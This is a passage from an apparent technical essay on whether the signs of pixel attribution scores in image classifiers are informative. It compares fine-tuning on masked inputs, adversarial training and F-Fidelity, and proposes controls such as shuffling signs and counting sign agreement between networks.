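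The experiments are more persuasive on this point. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and random labels, so anything the networks learned was spurious. More dropout reduced the learned effects, especially those involving many features. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that dropout weakens interactions between inputs and reports experiments that agree. According to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), dropout removes the interactions that involve the most features and only slightly affects the simpler ones.

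If training weakened the interactions between pixels, signed scores would gain a lot and unsigned scores less, because a correct signed ranking gives the widest possible gap between the masking curves when pixels act separately. The same pattern would appear if training only revealed existing signs, so the masking curves alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Networks before and after fine-tuning

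If training on masked inputs hardly changes a network, it is more likely that the training reveals signs that were already there. Hesse and colleagues compared networks before and after fine-tuning on images with one missing patch. They measured the average absolute difference in the probability of the correct class and in the Grad-CAM maps, and compared these with the differences between two ordinary networks of different designs.

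| Networks compared | Difference in probability | Difference in Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before and after | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, before and after | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 and ordinary VGG-16 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

They also picked channels at random from the last convolutional layer and found the images that activated each one most strongly. The images were more or less the same before and after fine-tuning.

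The fine-tuned networks evidently stayed close to the originals, but the comparison does not show whether the signs of pixel scores changed. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, and its maps are too coarse to show neighbouring pixels with opposite signs. The average difference can also be small even when many signs have changed, since a change from +0.02 to −0.02 is a difference of only 0.04.

The result also doesn't carry over to Brocki and Chung's networks, which were trained much more heavily on masked images. Hesse and colleagues took a trained network and trained it for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data), with an initial learning rate of 0.001 for the ResNet-50. Brocki and Chung trained their ImageNet network for 90 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.1, and scattered dots and squares over the masked images. Their networks' accuracy also fell slightly, while that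 of Hesse and colleagues' ResNet-50 rose.

The patch test itself is better evidence that signs are informative in ordinary networks. Signed Integrated Gradients did better than its absolute version before fine-tuning, so the advantage can't come from masked training. The rankings of all the methods with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89. But signed gradient times input did worse than its absolute version both with and without fine-tuning, so the result supports the signs of Integrated Gradients rather than signs in general. The test also used scores summed over a sixteenth of the image, so it gives little evidence about the signs of individual pixels.

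### Gradients of robustly trained networks

Other kinds of training can greatly change how informative gradients are. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered slightly to make it fail. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compares the gradients of these networks with those of ordinary ones, using a test similar to ROAR. The researchers kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on the resulting images and measured its accuracy. They then did the same for the pixels with the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first.

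For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever fewer than 40 per cent of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks the difference was positive, and it grew when the training allowed larger alterations.

A retraining test can mislead, so the researchers also built images in which they knew which part determined the class. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and setting the whole meaningless block to zero almost never changed a prediction. Even so, the gradients of the ordinary networks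 highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted it correctly. The researchers therefore suspect that an ordinary network's gradient for one image also highlights places that matter only in other images. They call this feature leakage.

Masking artifacts can't explain this failure, because masking the meaningless block did almost no harm. The ordinary gradients were a poor guide to what the prediction depended on, and a different training method improved them without any loss of accuracy. The same could have happened in Brocki and Chung's networks, but this is only an analogy. The study looked at the size of gradients, not their sign, and adversarial alterations differ from random masks.

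Brocki and Chung suggest adding adversarial training to their method to rule out artifacts with more confidence. That would probably make the masking test more reliable, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the ordinary network's signs were accurate.

### Shuffling the signs

A few further experiments could show whether training on masked inputs reveals signs that were hidden or changes the network. The easiest is to keep the size of every score and shuffle the signs among pixels whose scores have similar sizes. This preserves any tendency for positive scores to be larger than negative ones, and that tendency alone could produce some area between the masking curves.

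Shuffling the signs would be most informative on an ordinary network, such as Brocki and Chung's for Food101. If the area for signed Integrated Gradients fell to about zero after shuffling, the signs must have carried some information before any masked training. If the area hardly changed, it came from the sizes of the scores. The signs could still be correct in that case, because strong artifacts could hide their effect. On the retrained network, shuffling would only confirm that that network's own signs matter.

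### Scoring one network and masking another

A stronger control would be to compute the scores on the ordinary network and measure the effect of masking on the retrained one. If artifacts had made good signs look wrong, the ordinary network's signed scores should do better than its unsigned scores in this test.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) use nearly this design in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the network on randomly masked inputs, then use the copy to test explanations of the original. During the test they remove a random selection of the top-scored features, and never a larger share of the input than they masked in training. This also makes the mask less likely to form a pattern that happens to fool the network.

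To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and asked whether the test ranked the noisier versions as worse. The table gives the results for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 when the top-scored features were removed. I reversed the signs of the correlations so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the opposite order.

| Explanation | Original network | ROAR | Fine-tuned copy |
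|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared (SquareGrad) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |

When Grad-CAM maps were tested on the original network, noisier maps scored better, and only testing on the fine-tuned copy ranked them in roughly the right order. Explanations of the original evidently still contained useful information about the copy. This is evidence that ordinary networks contain hidden information, but Zheng and colleagues define scores as zero or positive, so the signs remain untested. Repeating the procedure with signed scores would test them.

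Success would be easier to interpret than failure, because the ordinary network's signs could fail on the retrained network and still be right about the ordinary one, as the duplicate features show. Two networks trained from different random starting weights will also disagree somewhat, whatever the training data. Starting the masked training from the ordinary network's weights, as Zheng and colleagues do, would help, as would retraining only the last layer. Scores from a second ordinary network trained with another seed would show how much disagreement to expect, as in Jain and colleagues' LIME test.

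### Counting signs that agree

The most direct comparison is to count the pixels whose scores have the same sign in both networks. If 60 per cent of the scores are positive in each network and the signs are unrelated, the networks would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the pixels by chance. Large and small scores need separate counts, since a tiny change can reverse the sign of a score close to zero.

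*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare signed word scores from language models fine-tuned in three ways. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 when it is a negative multiple. But a few large scores can dominate this measure. The lists (10, 1, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.94, although three of the four signs differ.

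*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) subtracts each word's Integrated Gradients score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. In its example, "headache" had the highest score after fine-tuning, but the score for "mild" had increased the most with all three random seeds. The difference shows how much a score changed but not whether its sign flipped, since a change of −0.2 could take a score from +0.3 to +0.1 or from +0.1 to −0.1.

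If agreement among the large scores is high, and well above what two seeds produce by chance, Brocki and Chung's results would be informative about ordinary networks too. If agreement is low, the results would apply only to networks trained on masked images.

Researchers may also be able to avoid masked training. An ordinary vision transformer can skip patches with little disturbance, so they could compare signed and unsigned scores on it directly, though only for whole patches. Text classifiers might work too. Zheng and colleagues found that their ordinary LSTM classifiers ranked the degraded explanations almost perfectly without fine-tuning, which suggests that missing words disturbed them much less than missing pixels disturb an image network.
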